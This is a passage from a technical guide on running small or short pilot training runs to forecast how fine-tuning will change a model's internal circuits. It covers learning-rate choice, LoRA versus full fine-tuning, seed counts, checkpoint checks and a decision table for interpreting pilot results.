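A short pilot can use the full run's learning rate, but the same rate may suit a small model badly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 23 datasets and compared the resulting ranking of the datasets with that from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. For one pair of datasets, a slight increase in the small model's rate reversed which was better. With a tiny rate for the small model, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95.

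Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b,$$

where $a$ measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and $b$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose one dataset has $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, and another has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 2$. At $\eta = 0.01$, the first lowers the loss slightly more (0.0095 compared with 0.0089). At $\eta = 0.1$, it lowers the loss by only 0.05, while the other lowers it by 0.08.

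A tiny learning rate is reasonable for comparing datasets, and Chen and colleagues' extrapolation also worked better with small rates. It makes less sense when the pilot's circuit will be used directly as the forecast, because that circuit will be almost the same as the static baseline. For a small-model pilot of that kind, the developer can try several rates, choose the one with the best validation loss, and keep the schedule the same shape as in the full run, with the same share of updates spent on warm-up and decay.

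The effect of a badly chosen learning rate can also be mistaken for seed variance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a prompt-safety classification task, using 15 seeds for each. When the researchers chose a learning rate for each method separately, the standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy across seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 percentage points, and the two methods' average accuracies were within half a point of each other. A developer who had measured LoRA's spread across seeds at the original rate would have overestimated it threefold. The study measured accuracy, but unstable training could plausibly make circuits vary more too.

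### Matching the tuning method and starting checkpoint

If the full run will train all the weights, a LoRA pilot on the full-size model saves memory but will probably underestimate how much the model changes. In the reinforcement learning runs that *What Broke & Why* describes, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. It also left the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer unchanged, because its adapters didn't cover them. A pilot with this setup can't show any change in those layers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports research in which LoRA shifted a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, and other research in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate.

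The evidence on mechanisms is more reassuring. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* found that circuits changed in very similar ways under LoRA and full fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found clear traces of fine-tuning with both methods, and slightly stronger ones with full fine-tuning. A LoRA pilot could therefore help predict the algorithm that a full-parameter run will produce, but it is a poor basis for predicting the size of a change.

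Even if both runs use LoRA at the same rank, a small-model pilot gives each matrix relatively more freedom to change than the full run does. For a square matrix of width $d$, LoRA of rank $r$ trains $2r/d$ times as many numbers as the matrix contains. At rank 8, that is about 1.1% for a width of 1,500 and 0.3% for a width of 5,000. Repeating the pilot at a lower rank would show whether the forecast depends on this difference.

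A short pilot can easily start from the same checkpoint as the full run. If the full run is the last of several training stages, though, a pilot that starts from the original pretrained model will miss the changes from the earlier stages, so the developer may have to wait for those stages to finish before running the pilot. The static baseline should also come from the checkpoint where the full run starts.

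In a small-model pilot, the small model should have gone through the same training stages as the large one. Developers sometimes train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation, and this may affect how the smaller models represent what they learn. Szablewski and colleagues used each of their models to teach its behaviour to a model from another family. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the method for interpreting activations identified it in the students only 16% of the time, compared with 41% for directly trained models. Two starting checkpoints that behave alike may therefore still differ internally.

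### Setting the seeds and recording the forecast

The number of seeds depends on how much uncertainty the claim allows. In the crossed design, suppose the old circuit's share has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds in every type of run, and that the results are independent. With $n$ seeds for each of the three pilot conditions, the difference between the forecast and the actual result has a standard deviation of

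$$0.05\sqrt{1 + \frac{3}{n}}.$$

This is 0.10 with one seed and 0.063 with five. Two standard deviations on either side of 0.75 give a range of 0.55 to 0.95 with one seed and 0.62 to 0.88 with five. Even unlimited seeds would leave a range of 0.65 to 0.85, because the full run's result also varies with its own seed. Predicting whether a rare replacement will happen takes many more runs than forecasting an average share.

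These ranges cover only differences between seeds, so the forecaster should widen them to allow for a late change that differs between model sizes. The forecaster might write: "The old circuit will carry 0.75 of the task effect at the end of the run. The value has an 80% chance of falling between 0.60 and 0.90, and a 10% chance of falling below 0.50."

The record should also include the static baseline's forecast, the prompts, the corruption method, the search settings and the starting checkpoint. It helps to set aside some prompts that aren't used to analyse the pilot. If possible, someone who hasn't seen the forecast should search for the circuit in the finished model, since small choices in the search can move the result toward what the researcher expects.

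### Checking and revising during the full run

The developer should choose the checkpoints before the full run starts. Changes often come quickly at first, so it makes sense to space the checkpoints further apart as the run goes on, such as after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the updates. With attribution patching, five searches of the large model would take less than 0.04% of the run's compute. Storage is a larger burden, since each checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. With LoRA, the developer only needs to save the adapters.

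The check at 1% tests whether the short pilot's setup matched the full run's. If both used the same seed, data order and schedule, their circuits should match at this point, apart from measurement error and small numerical differences. A larger difference suggests that some condition differed, so the forecast may not apply to the full run.

The developer can compare later checks of the large model with the small-model pilot. Suppose the old circuit's share in the small model was 0.90 after 1% of the updates, 0.85 after 10% and 0.70 at the end. If the large model's share was 0.95 after 1%, the crossed design subtracts the small model's loss of 0.05 and predicts 0.90 after 10%. If the actual share is 0.80, the large model has lost 0.15, three times as much as the small one. It will end at 0.35 if it keeps changing three times as fast as the small model, or at 0.65 if its remaining change is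 the same as the small model's. The revised forecast should cover both possibilities, and the developer should budget for a new circuit analysis.

Apparent new mechanisms need a separate test before they change the verdict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that methods that break activations down into interpretable features and look for those found only in the tuned model can produce false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a model represents a feature, and these methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. Even a new feature may have no causal effect on the task. The developer can disable the suspected mechanism in the tuned model to see whether task performance changes, then test whether the corresponding components could already perform the same function in the starting model, as the additional heads in Goat-7B partly could.

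Revisions should not overwrite the original forecast. A forecast made after 90% of the run is much easier to get right than one made before the run starts, so each should have its own score. Only the original forecast's score shows whether the pilot was worth running.

### From pilot results to decisions

The developer should first compare repeated searches of one model, then seeds, then pilots. Several rows of the table can apply to the same set of pilots.

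| Pilot result | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of pilot agree, and so do their seeds | A forecast of the algorithm; for named heads, only the short pilot is evidence | Record the forecast and start the full run with the planned checks |
| Both pilots match the static baseline | Reuse, but only weakly if training has hardly changed the models | Check whether behaviour and attribution scores have changed; if not, train for longer |
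| The small model switches to a new algorithm late, and the short pilot shows reuse | A possible late change in the full run | Lower the probability of reuse and extend the short pilot past the point where the small model switched |
| The small model switches early, and the short pilot shows reuse | A difference between model sizes | Compare the two starting models on the task and add a middle size |
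| The short pilot shows replacement, and the small-model pilot shows reuse | Replacement in the full run, unless a later change reverses it | Give more weight to the large model and test whether the small one can learn the task |
| Seeds disagree more than repeated searches of one model do | A probability, not a firm verdict | Train more seeds and plan a new circuit search after the full run |
| Seeds disagree no more than repeated searches of one model do | No evidence of seed variance | Use more prompts if the forecast needs greater precision |
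| The change rate falls to the level of measurement error before the learning rate decays | A forecast of components, if nothing new emerges later | Track components below the cut-off and keep the later checks |
| The change rate stays steady | No forecast of components; a forecast of the algorithm only if the roles have settled | Lengthen the pilot or limit the claim to the algorithm |
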